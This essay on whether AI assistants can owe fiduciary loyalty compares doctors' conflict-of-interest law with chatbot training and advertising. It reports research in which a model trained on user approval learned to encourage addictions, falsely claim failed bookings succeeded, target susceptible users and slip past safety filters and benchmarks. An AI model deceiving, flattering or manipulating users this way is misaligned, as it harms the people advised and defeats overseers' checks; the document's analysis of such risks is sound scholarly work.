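Halabi (2020) goes further in *Against Fiduciary Utopianism* and argues that courts have policed doctors' conflicts of interest badly. He credits the improvement to narrow statutes, many of which doctors helped write. Some forbid kickbacks, and the "sunshine" laws require companies that court doctors to disclose their payments publicly. If Halabi is right, proposals to make AI companies fiduciaries "as doctors are" borrow the part of medical regulation that has worked least well. A ban on paid recommendations would be easier to enforce than a general duty of loyalty.

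### Who could owe the duty

Moore also sued the university, a researcher it employed, and the two companies. The Supreme Court of California held that none of them had a fiduciary relationship with him, because none was his physician. They could be liable only on the basis of Golde's conduct. This matters for AI because when a program answers the patient, there is no physician in Golde's position, only the organisation that runs the service and the businesses that pay it. In Moore's case, parties like these owed him no loyalty of their own.

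Before chatbots became popular, the American constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that companies which collect personal data resemble doctors and lawyers. These companies invite trust and know far more about their users than the users know about them, and the users can't check what they do. He would therefore forbid them to use the data against the people who supplied it. This duty is weaker than a doctor's, and a company could still earn money from targeted advertising.

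In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to treating technology companies as fiduciaries for their users. The directors of a typical American technology company already owe fiduciary duties to its stockholders. If the company makes its money by selling users' attention to advertisers, loyalty to users would require it to give up its main business, and a duty weak enough to let that business continue would do little to protect them. Doctors don't usually make their living by holding patients' attention. Khan and Pozen also doubted that courts could enforce such a duty across a vast number of users, and feared that the flattering label would replace stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant firms.

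The stockholder objection is weaker for some AI developers. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh other people's interests against profit. But permission to consider users' interests is much less than a duty to users, and it gives them no grounds to sue.

*AI Loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey, Surden and colleagues, 2020) argues that an AI assistant could be more loyal than a human professional because it has no interests of its own. Unlike Golde, a program has no stake in 75,000 shares and no career to advance, which is a real advantage. But Golde's interest did harm through his recommendations, and a program's recommendations can serve its developer's interests just as well. The assistant would be more loyal than the doctor only if nobody else's interests influenced its training or instructions, so the claim describes what a developer could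 build more than what people can expect to find.

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) looks at organisations that are already fiduciaries and want to automate some of their work, as an investment adviser might. It is therefore clear from the start who owes the duty. The designer has to understand the setting, identify whom the system serves, work out those people's best interests, and build the system to be loyal to them and suitably careful. Working out the interests is likely to be the hard step for a general chatbot, because its developer does not know whether the person asking "tell me about childbirth" is a patient or a student, whereas an investment adviser knows what the client's money is for.

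Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, bases the duty on how chatbots present themselves. A system that sounds attentive and gives personal advice behaves like an adviser, so it should meet an adviser's standard. Erickson wants conflicts disclosed, eliminated or treated as grounds for refusing to answer. A chatbot whose owner has taken money from payday lenders would have to say so when someone asks about small-business loans. Grok, which is made by one of Elon Musk's companies, might remind users who ask about Musk that it is unlikely to be neutral. The notice could appear at the top of the message, but the coin-jar results make it hard to put much faith in disclosure. A warning may be better than nothing when the user can easily look elsewhere, but refusing to answer or removing the payment would protect people more.

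Erickson answers the objection that nobody can owe loyalty through a hammer or a stove by arguing that hammers do not act as advisers, and that the companies could owe the duty anyway. Erickson also rejects the complaint that the standard is impractical, since law firms and medical offices already work under it. But clients usually pay the law firm that owes them loyalty. A chatbot with free users and paying advertisers has the problem Khan and Pozen described.

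Lange puts the duty on the developer from the outset. Developers choose the model's training, its persona, what it remembers and when it changes, and users can't see these choices or protect themselves from them. The same is true of many products, but Lange argues that an undertaking makes this relationship fiduciary. A company that builds an assistant to express constant concern for the user has in effect promised to act for the user, whatever the terms of service say. He compares this with relationships that the law treats as fiduciary because of how they develop in practice, even though they fit no formal category such as trustee.

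This reasoning applies to a companion app, and Lange thinks it also applies to a general assistant that somebody has used for months and told about their life. It is much weaker for a person who asks one question and leaves. It also doesn't necessarily cover a model that people download and run on their own computers, where no developer is monitoring or adjusting it. The duty of loyalty therefore has a gap similar to the one in the duty to disclose risks, since a stranger's single question may involve neither the relationship that loyalty requires nor the decision that disclosure requires.

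### Can a developer separate engagement from the answer?

Lange's most important claim is that AI makes it harder to neutralise a conflict of interest. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, and he thinks the same separation exists in medicine. A hospital can put a surgeon on a salary without changing what she knows about surgery. But a commercial AI assistant may have been trained to increase how long people stay and how often they return. If so, the developer's financial interest is part of the process that produced the advice, and nobody knows how to remove it cleanly.

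Suppose a worried patient asks about a symptom, and the model can give a frank reply or a soothing one. The frank reply has a benefit to her of 8 and leads to one more message, while the soothing one has a benefit of 5 and leads to four more. The developer scores each reply as its benefit plus *w* times the number of further messages. The frank reply scores 8 + *w* and the soothing reply 5 + 4*w*, so the soothing one scores higher when *w* exceeds 1. A developer who wants to be loyal can set *w* to zero and retrain the model.

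That works only if the developer can measure the benefit separately. In practice it may have only a signal such as whether the patient came back, which mixes the benefit with the number of messages. If the signal equals the benefit plus twice the number of messages, the frank reply scores 10 and the soothing one scores 13, and the developer has no *w* to set to zero.

Lange allows for this by distinguishing three kinds of training signal. Signals that track users' benefit create no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings track benefit imperfectly, and relying on them is at first a failure of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows about the fault and leaves it alone because correcting it would reduce engagement. Only measures tied to retention or revenue are a conflict of interest in themselves. His claim therefore applies to assistants whose training or design is shaped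 by such measures, and it does not show that every commercial assistant is one of them.

He probably oversimplifies the human case too. The California judges worried that Golde's interest might have affected him without his noticing. In the coin experiment, advisers paid for high guesses also gave somewhat higher private estimates, even though they earned a bonus for accuracy. That difference may be due to chance. A surgeon who has spent twenty years on commission may keep recommending operations after the hospital puts her on a salary. AI is easier to deal with in one respect, because an inspector with access could read its training objective and check whether it rewards engagement, whereas nobody can read a doctor's motives.

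Checking the training objective would not be enough, though. A company could train a model with no reference to engagement, try two finished versions on the public, and release the one that brought more people back. It would still have selected the model's answers for engagement. This is a good reason to take Lange's institutional measures seriously. He wants separate teams for engagement figures and for decisions that affect users, outside review of training and evaluation, records of why decisions were made, and people who are accountable for those decisions.

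OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults who use the free version or the cheapest subscription. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers, prevent them from influencing the answers, and keep them away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It also said it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. If OpenAI keeps these promises, an advertisement is similar to a poster in a doctor's waiting room, and Lange's objection that the interest cannot be separated from the advice is much weaker. Keeping advertisements away from health would nearly eliminate the conflict in the area where the comparison with doctors matters most.

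The company still earns more when people see more advertisements, and they see more when they talk for longer. Anthropic gave this as a reason for keeping advertising out of its chatbot, Claude, in *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026). It argued that even advertisements that don't influence the answers would create an incentive to optimise for engagement. Anthropic isn't neutral, because it sells subscriptions and had a competitor to criticise, but the argument is sound. A company that sells subscriptions still has an interest in keeping customers, but it has less interest in long conversations, because each message from a customer who pays a flat fee adds to its costs.

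Both companies have also published rules for their models that forbid steering users for the company's commercial benefit. OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists revenue for OpenAI among the goals the assistant must not pursue. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) lets the model consider legal or reputational harm that its own conduct might cause the company, but otherwise gives Anthropic's interests no special weight in Claude's advice. These rules are stricter about money than any Golde had to follow in 1976, and outsiders can compare the models' answers against them.

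They do not settle the matter by Lange's standard, because loyalty concerns the conditions under which a developer makes decisions. A developer that corrects its model's behaviour still has an interest in engagement, which puts the same pressure on its next decision. Erickson asserts that current chatbots are designed to maximise engagement, while OpenAI denies optimising for time spent. Users cannot tell from their own conversations who is right. An auditor would have to see what the company trains on and how it decides which version to release.

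Removing every commercial interest would not eliminate sycophancy. Lange notes that it arises wherever developers train models on human ratings, so even a charity with no advertisers or stockholders could produce a sycophantic model.

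## Training on user approval: an experiment in which the answerer learned to target some users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues rewarded a language model only for the approval of simulated users. The model learned to encourage users' worst impulses, even though nobody had anything to sell. In one version, it did so only with users who would approve.

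Developers have traditionally paid people to rate answers. User ratings are free, keep arriving as long as people use the product, and measure customer satisfaction, which companies want to increase. Some chatbot companies already train on these ratings.

### The simulated users

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to avoid harmful answers and released for anyone to download. Before they trained it further, it behaved well in nearly all of their test conversations.

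The users were also programs. One language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, each with a person and a problem, and another played the person and estimated how that person would rate the reply. There were four kinds of conversation.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk about a problem such as drinking, gambling or violence | Support for giving in to the urge | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical tips |
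| Booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event when the booking system fails | Not hearing about the failure | To report a successful booking, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something risky for the first time | Advice that leads to the risky choice, which the simulation makes enjoyable | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with any view, however extreme |

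The researchers trained the model in rounds. In each round, the model held a batch of conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers selected the best-rated and worst-rated ones. They then adjusted the model to make replies like the best more likely and replies like the worst less likely, and began the next round with the adjusted model. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a good or bad label for each conversation, much like a thumbs-up button. Higher-scoring replies arose only through random variation in the model's output. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued.

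### Two users in a hundred

In this first version of the experiment, every user rewarded bad answers. That is plausible for the booking failures, which users can't see, but not for therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth than encouragement to drink. The researchers therefore split the therapy users into those who would reward encouragement and those who would reward good advice.

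The model received a short profile with each user's message, like the notes a chatbot with a memory might keep. One profile describes a 49-year-old IT manager who has smoked for more than 25 years, has just learned that he has high blood pressure, and tends to follow the advice of people he sees as authorities. He asks whether it is too late to quit. Another describes a 31-year-old nurse who is dedicated and eager to improve, and who spent the money for her advanced courses on lottery tickets. She wants help to stop buying them.

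Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the researchers left any mention of gullibility out of the user profiles, so other differences in how the users presented themselves must have been enough.

Training leads to this targeting because it earns a higher score. Suppose each satisfied user is worth one point, and that out of every hundred users, 98 are satisfied only by good advice and 2 only by encouragement. Giving everyone good advice earns 98 points, and giving everyone encouragement earns 2. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each the answer it prefers earns 100. The gain is only two points, but the score has no penalty for targeting.

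The problem is also hard to find because only 2 percent of users are susceptible. An inspector who reads fifty conversations at random has a 36 percent chance of seeing no susceptible users (0.98^50). A surgeon who recommends unnecessary operations to everyone is easier to detect, because the surgeon's numbers will stand out in the hospital's statistics.

### How the fixes fared

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data.

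The researchers then used another language model to remove conversations it judged harmful before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the blatant cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users might never suspect that such a question was manipulative, whereas they would eventually discover a missing booking.

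Standard published tests for sycophancy and toxic language were not much help either. The trained models' scores often barely differed from the original model's, and the model that targeted 2 percent of users showed no difference. Adding safety training improved the scores without making the therapy conversations much safer. This is arguably worse than no improvement, because a developer might rely on those scores when deciding whether to release the model.

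A language model judge could recognise the blatant cases if it read conversations like those used in training, but it often missed subtler steering. Usually only the developer has such conversations.

The researchers also had one model write out its reasoning before it replied. In its reasoning, the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes defended deceiving the user for the same purpose. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion from this reasoning.

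### What simulated users can show

The experiment is good evidence that a fairly crude training method can find and exploit users who reward harmful answers, if their messages distinguish them from other users. Harmful behaviour also increased in models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about people. The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so we cannot infer how many real smokers would give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that told them to keep smoking. Real people may also be harder to tell apart than characters whom a language model wrote to be either easily led or independent. The researchers call the risky-advice setting unrealistic because the harmful choice always has a pleasant outcome. And because the users were simulated, the experiment did not test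 whether the advice would change what a person did.

Williams and colleagues did not experiment on real users because repeated rounds of training on live conversations would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They point to a study by Wen and others from the same autumn, in which training on human ratings led models to convince raters that wrong answers to factual and programming questions were right. The models had no profiles of those raters, so they could exploit only weaknesses that most people share. A user who tells a chatbot about his job, his marriage and his blood pressure gives it much more information to use.

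### Real people and flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues have since tested how flattering answers affect real people and how people rate those answers (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, March 2026).

The researchers first measured how often 11 widely used models approve of what a user has done or plans to do. On average, the models approved 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also took 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only cases in which the forum had judged that they were. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of these cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports an example from the study in which somebody had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that the lack of bins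 meant visitors should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

These percentages cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, and the typical model gave such a reply to fewer than a third of general requests for advice. The models also belong to a generation that developers have largely replaced.

In the most realistic of the experiments with people, 800 Americans each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it in eight exchanges with a chatbot. The researchers had set up the chatbot to approve of what half of them had done, about as readily as commercial models do, and to disapprove of what the others had done. The people who received approval rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than the others did and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

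The effects were larger when another 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. Among those who wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50 percent after an approving one.

In all the experiments, people rated the approving replies as better, by 9 to 15 percent. They also trusted the approving chatbot more and were more willing to come back to it. Many called it "objective" or "fair". This is the fact that simulated users could not supply. On average, real people do reward answers that make them worse at judging their own conduct, so training on their ratings would favour such answers. (OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o for excessive flattery in April 2025.)

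The study has no neutral chatbot for comparison because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. So part of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves, and in a real quarrel that doubt could be mistaken. The participants were all Americans, and the researchers measured their intentions after one conversation, not whether they later apologised. The researchers also did not look for targeting, so the 2 percent result is still based on simulated users.

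In one of their experiments, with 801 people, they told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but its approval affected their judgment just as much.

### A bias with no interest to declare

Golde, the doctor in the *Moore* case, knew about his shares, and the law could require him to disclose them. The model that encouraged the smoker had no shares to disclose, and nobody stood to profit from his cigarettes.

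In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say, roughly, that an AI system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the score the system receives in training, regardless of anyone's wishes. A researcher can look for incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If a path leads from the system's answer through the user's beliefs or mood to the system's score, the system has an incentive to influence those beliefs or that mood. Thumbs-up training always contains such a path, because the user has to read the answer before rating it. A model may still fail to act on an incentive because it has had too little training, or because it cannot influence people enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

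A developer should tell users that it trains on their ratings, but this would help them much less than learning that a doctor owns shares in a drug company. A patient who knows about the shares knows which drug to be suspicious of. The smoker, even if told about the training, would not know whether the model had tailored its answer to him, or in which direction. In the political setting, the same model flattered socialists and conservatives alike, so no single correction would work for both.

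A doctor's shareholding exists on paper, where a hospital or a court can find it even if the doctor doesn't notice his own bias. The counterpart in the trained model is a statistical link between how certain users write and how they rate answers. This link is spread over billions of numbers and can shape the advice without anyone knowing about it. Asking the model is not a reliable way to find it either. When Williams and colleagues confronted a model about its tailored advice, it tended either to refuse to continue or to admit the tailoring and defend it.

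The developer knows that it trains on ratings, so it can disclose the pressure this creates and look for the consequences. It can disclose a particular bias only after finding it.

### Selling a remedy with true statements

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows why a rule against false statements by models would not solve the problem. In its example, a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible must report results honestly but can choose which tests and witnesses to use. The example's numbers also fit a question about health.

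Suppose a woman asks an AI whether a herbal remedy works. Thirty percent of such remedies do, so she starts out 30% confident that this one does. She will buy it if her confidence reaches 50%. The AI has the correct answer, and its training rewarded it for sales.

She would never buy if it told her nothing, and if it told her everything, she would buy the 30 percent of remedies that work.

But even a useless remedy usually has something true to be said for it, such as a small trial that happened to go well. Let the answerer report favourable evidence whenever the remedy works, and also in a share *q* of the cases where it does not. In the remaining cases it reports that the remedy has failed. She then hears favourable evidence with probability 0.3 + 0.7*q*. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, her belief after a favourable answer is

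0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*).

After a favourable answer, the probability that a remedy works is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7*q*), which is at least 0.5 as long as *q* is no more than 3/7. At *q* = 3/7, the answerer gives a favourable answer for all 30 of the remedies that work and for 30 of the 70 that do not. The user then buys 60 percent of the time, twice as often as she would with full information, although every statement she has heard is true.

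No other way of selecting evidence would sell more to a rational asker who knows how the answerer selects it. Her belief, averaged over the answers she might get, must equal the 0.3 she started with. If she buys in a share *x* of cases and her belief is at least 0.5 each time, then 0.5*x* cannot exceed 0.3, so *x* cannot exceed 0.6.

The asker gains nothing from consulting the answerer. Without it, she would have bought nothing and been right about the 70 useless remedies. After consulting it, she is right about the 30 that work and the 40 it warned her against, which is still 70 out of 100. Both kinds of error count equally here because a threshold of 0.5 implies that she minds buying a useless remedy as much as missing a good one. With full information, she would have been right about all 100.

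### Why a trained model fits the assumption

The result depends on the answerer deciding in advance how often it will report favourable evidence, and then keeping to that decision. A human salesman would find this difficult because, when selling a useless remedy, he would always do better to mention the one good trial. Customers who expected this would stop believing him, since he would report favourable evidence for good and bad remedies alike.

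A trained model follows a policy set in advance, so it doesn't face that temptation. Its developer fixed its internal numbers before the asker typed anything, and those numbers determine how likely it is to give each answer. Its replies may vary between conversations, but the probabilities stay the same until the developer changes the model or its instructions.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the asker knows the policy, which doesn't fit a chatbot. The judge in their example knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, and she still convicts 60 percent of the time. An answerer could do as well against an asker who knows its policy, so telling her about the policy would not protect her. If she wrongly assumed that the answerer reports favourable evidence only for remedies that work, she would believe every favourable answer, and the answerer could sell her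 all hundred remedies.

A duty to disclose the unfavourable trials as well would help, but it would cover only what the answerer has found. American prosecutors have to hand over important evidence that favours the accused, yet the prosecutor in the example does better than full disclosure would allow because he also decides what to investigate. An AI that searches the web before it answers similarly chooses what to search for. If its training rewards sales, it could learn to search in places where useless remedies often look good, and then report everything it found.

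### Scoring answers that nobody has read

A hospital can stop paying a surgeon commission, but it cannot choose what she cares about. An AI developer chooses the score used to train the model, so it can try to remove the asker's reaction from that score altogether.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to do this. In this field, an oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke worried that a very capable oracle might talk its users into giving it more power, but their solution would also apply to an answerer that talks people into buying herbs.

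In their design, which they call a counterfactual oracle, the system occasionally hides an answer from everyone and later scores it for accuracy against what happens in the world. Every other answer goes to the person who asked and gets no reward. The oracle's reward is *I* × *S*, where *S* is the accuracy score and *I* is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 if somebody read it. The oracle has to choose its answer without access to the value of *I*. Since it gets a reward only when nobody reads the answer, choosing words for their effect on a reader doesn't increase its reward.

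The accuracy score also has to be highest, on average, when the oracle reports the probability it believes. One such score is the negative squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the remedy works, 0 if it does not). Suppose an oracle thinks a remedy has a 0.3 chance of working. If it reports 0.3, its expected score is −(0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²), or −0.21. If it reports 0.5, which would be enough to make the asker buy, its expected score falls to −0.25.

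*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) checks the design with the same kind of arrow diagram that Carroll and colleagues recommend. The oracle's score no longer depends on what happens in the world where people read its answer, so it has no incentive to influence that world.

The design works only for questions whose answers somebody can check. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's medical example, an answer about whether a treatment will work is informative only if someone tries the treatment and records the result whenever the system hides its answer. That is feasible for a drug trial, but "tell me about childbirth" has no outcome to compare an answer with. The automatic checker also has to be immune to manipulation. The oracle learns only from the hidden answers, which have to be rare for it to be useful. A variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021)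 hides answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so real askers always get a reply. Its predictions would presumably depend on how well that imagined world matches the real one.

A counterfactual oracle also predicts what would happen if nobody heard the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small program that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies, whose profits changed when a forecast was published. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 once the public had read a forecast of 6. The program's errors fell to zero only on forecasts that stayed hidden. This may be a smaller fault in medicine than it seems, because a patient who asks what will happen if she ignores a lump wants that prediction, and everyone would be glad if hearing it helped her avoid the outcome.

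Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider allowing the oracle only a short list of safe answers, perhaps just yes or no. This might prevent an AI from persuading people to give it more power, but it would not stop the sale of useless remedies, because the answerer in the example needs only two answers, one favourable and one unfavourable.

Developers can approximate the separation today by having people other than the asker grade answers against a reliable answer key. The smoker's gratitude then does not affect the model's score. Without a reliable key, the score again depends partly on the graders' approval.

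### An answerer with no goal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that has no preference about what happens in the world, including what its users do. The paper contrasts it with systems trained to imitate or please people. One part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit well. The other part answers questions by averaging the predictions of those theories, so it reports a probability rather than committing to a single explanation. The developers would fix the training objective in advance and keep it independent of anything the answers cause in the world.

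An ordinary language model learns from text in which many people praise herbal remedies, and it may repeat the praise. The proposed system would instead treat "someone wrote that this remedy works" as a fact to explain. The remedy might work, or the writer might sell it. The system would then estimate the probability that the remedy works separately from the fact that someone said so.

The proposal is largely a research plan. Researchers had tried its main method only on narrow problems with short theories, and Bengio and colleagues say it remains to be shown how to scale it up. They also acknowledge that an answer can influence people even if the system has no goal. A prediction about an election may change the result, and sometimes any of several predictions would come true if the system announced it, which leaves the system free to choose among them. They suggest asking for predictions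 about a world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect, and using a second copy to block answers that would have unacceptable effects. They also warn that someone could build an agent around the system by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and then doing it.

Most people would also need more than a probability. The system might report a 30 percent chance that the remedy works, but someone still has to decide whether to mention the side effects, the price or the better-tested drug at the pharmacy, and how to word the answer. If a developer gave that job to an ordinary chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings, the asker's approval would again shape what she is told.

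## The 2026 persuasion trials: an answerer more persuasive than human experts

How far an AI can steer people by choosing what to tell them depends on how persuasive it is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, which included 18,978 written conversations and 6,923 participants. The AI systems were more persuasive than the humans, including champion debaters.

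In the first three experiments, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.

Some of the human persuaders were members of the public, and others had won a four-round online persuasion tournament. Another 56 were world championship debaters, who researched their issues beforehand, practised on real participants for about an hour and a half, and competed for cash bonuses of £1,000. The last 19 were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. They earned £140 an hour, saw the issues a week in advance and could also win prizes.

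In the first two experiments, the AI systems shifted opinions by 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. They beat the debaters by 6.0 points, and in the third experiment they beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. No individual human persuader did better than the AI average.

In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The researchers chose this charity to suit their human persuaders, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for it. People who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than a control group, and people who had talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. They also rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. The sums were tiny, so the result is weak evidence about larger gifts.

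### Slowing the AI down

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap in two ways. They gave 43 debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They also made some of the AI systems write messages about as long as a debater's and take about as long to reply.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
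|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | less than 1 | 0 |

The restricted AI and the coached debaters tied. Coaching may have helped less than the table suggests, because the uncoached debaters were only 4.6 points behind in the pooled experiments.

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far opinions moved. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference in persuasiveness between human and AI persuaders. On 100-point scales, participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower than the unrestricted AI for the strength of its arguments and for how much they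 had learned, but only about 7 points lower for how understood they felt.

This is good evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't show how. The researchers limited length and speed together, so it's unclear which limit mattered more. Long, rapid messages might persuade partly because they leave people little time to think of objections. But opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' did.

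### More facts, less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) had already shown the advantage of facts over other kinds of persuasion in trials with 76,977 British adults. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

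The models that persuaded best were less accurate. When told to concentrate on information, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent.

The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. A model that has to keep producing facts may run short of true ones.

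In the 2026 trials, listeners did not notice when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated as accurate ones with persuasion and with the feeling of having learned a lot.

### From persuading to answering

The researchers told the AI systems to persuade people about politics and charity. The trials therefore measure what an answerer could do if it aimed to change someone's mind, not the effect of ordinary answers to ordinary questions. Training on approval or sales can reward the same behaviour without an instruction to persuade.

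The trials also don't show that AI is more persuasive than a patient's own doctor. The persuaders were strangers to the participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention doctors who message their patients as a case where an existing relationship could make a human more effective.

Other researchers have found smaller effects when nobody told the AI to persuade. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots' summaries of historical events could shift readers' opinions. Yale University's press release for the study, *AI's hidden bias* (2026), calls the effects modest but warns that they could compound. In the preprint *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), one-sided information strongly affected attitudes to ranked-choice voting, and a flattering tone had a smaller effect. So the choice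 of facts can change people's opinions even in an ordinary search, but there is no good estimate of how large this effect is across the questions people usually ask.

### A duty to disclose sets a minimum

Medicine's remedy for an uninformed patient is more information. The law developed this remedy for doctors who said too little. An AI meant to persuade can disclose everything such a duty requires and then go on trying to persuade the user.

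Suppose a chatbot that earns money from bookings had advised Maree Whitaker, the Australian patient who lost the sight in her good eye. It makes 37 claims, all true. One is that surgery on her bad eye carries a 1 in 14,000 risk to the good one. The other 36 describe the surgeon's experience, the likely improvement in her appearance and the chance of recovering some sight. A grader who checks the transcript for material risks would pass it, because a disclosure standard doesn't limit what else the chatbot says.

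The UK Supreme Court warned against bombarding patients with information they could not grasp, whereas people in the trials felt that they had learned a great deal. A doctor can notice that a patient is confused, or the patient can complain, but someone who feels well informed has no reason to complain.

Persuading people with facts is arguably legitimate, because facts are reasons, and someone who hears 37 good reasons should change their view more than someone who hears 12. The equal effect of accurate and inaccurate claims doesn't refute this, since a sensible person who cannot check a claim may give it the same weight whether or not it is true. But the equal effect does mean that the listener's judgment provides little protection against errors. Even true reasons mislead if the answerer has picked them all from one side.

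A disclosure rule for AI would therefore need to cover the balance of an answer as well as its minimum contents. An auditor could partly measure balance by counting the claims for and against each option, with an automated process like the one Hackenburg and colleagues used to extract factual claims from the conversations and check them by searching the web. Equal numbers would be a bad target, because if one treatment is clearly better, an honest answer contains more claims in its favour. The auditor would have to know the medicine to judge whether an imbalance is justified.

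### Protections built for human advisers

Doctors may try to persuade. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court held that an obstetrician who prefers one treatment should explain why, once the patient knows the considerations on each side. It also quoted professional guidance that a doctor may recommend an option but must not pressure the patient to accept it. That rule is reasonable when the adviser is a person with limited time and ordinary powers of argument. But a ban on pressure might not cover an AI that people find pleasant and informative and that shifts their views more than a champion debater can.

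The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, tells them in *Decision making and consent* to give patients time to consider information before and after a decision. Its *Cosmetic interventions* guidance also forbids promotional tactics that might encourage ill-considered decisions. When the GMC was drafting that guidance, plastic surgeons said they already used a two-week cooling-off period, according to the BBC's *Doctors' cosmetic surgery guidance urges more honesty*.

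Two weeks may be too short to undo a persuasive conversation. In the earlier trials, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 trials, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. An effect can also fade without any reflection, because a patient may forget sound advice as readily as a sales pitch. Waiting does give the patient a chance to look things up or talk to someone else, though these studies did not test how much that helps. A wait is most valuable before an irreversible decision. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new decision to give, but people had already given away the first bonus.

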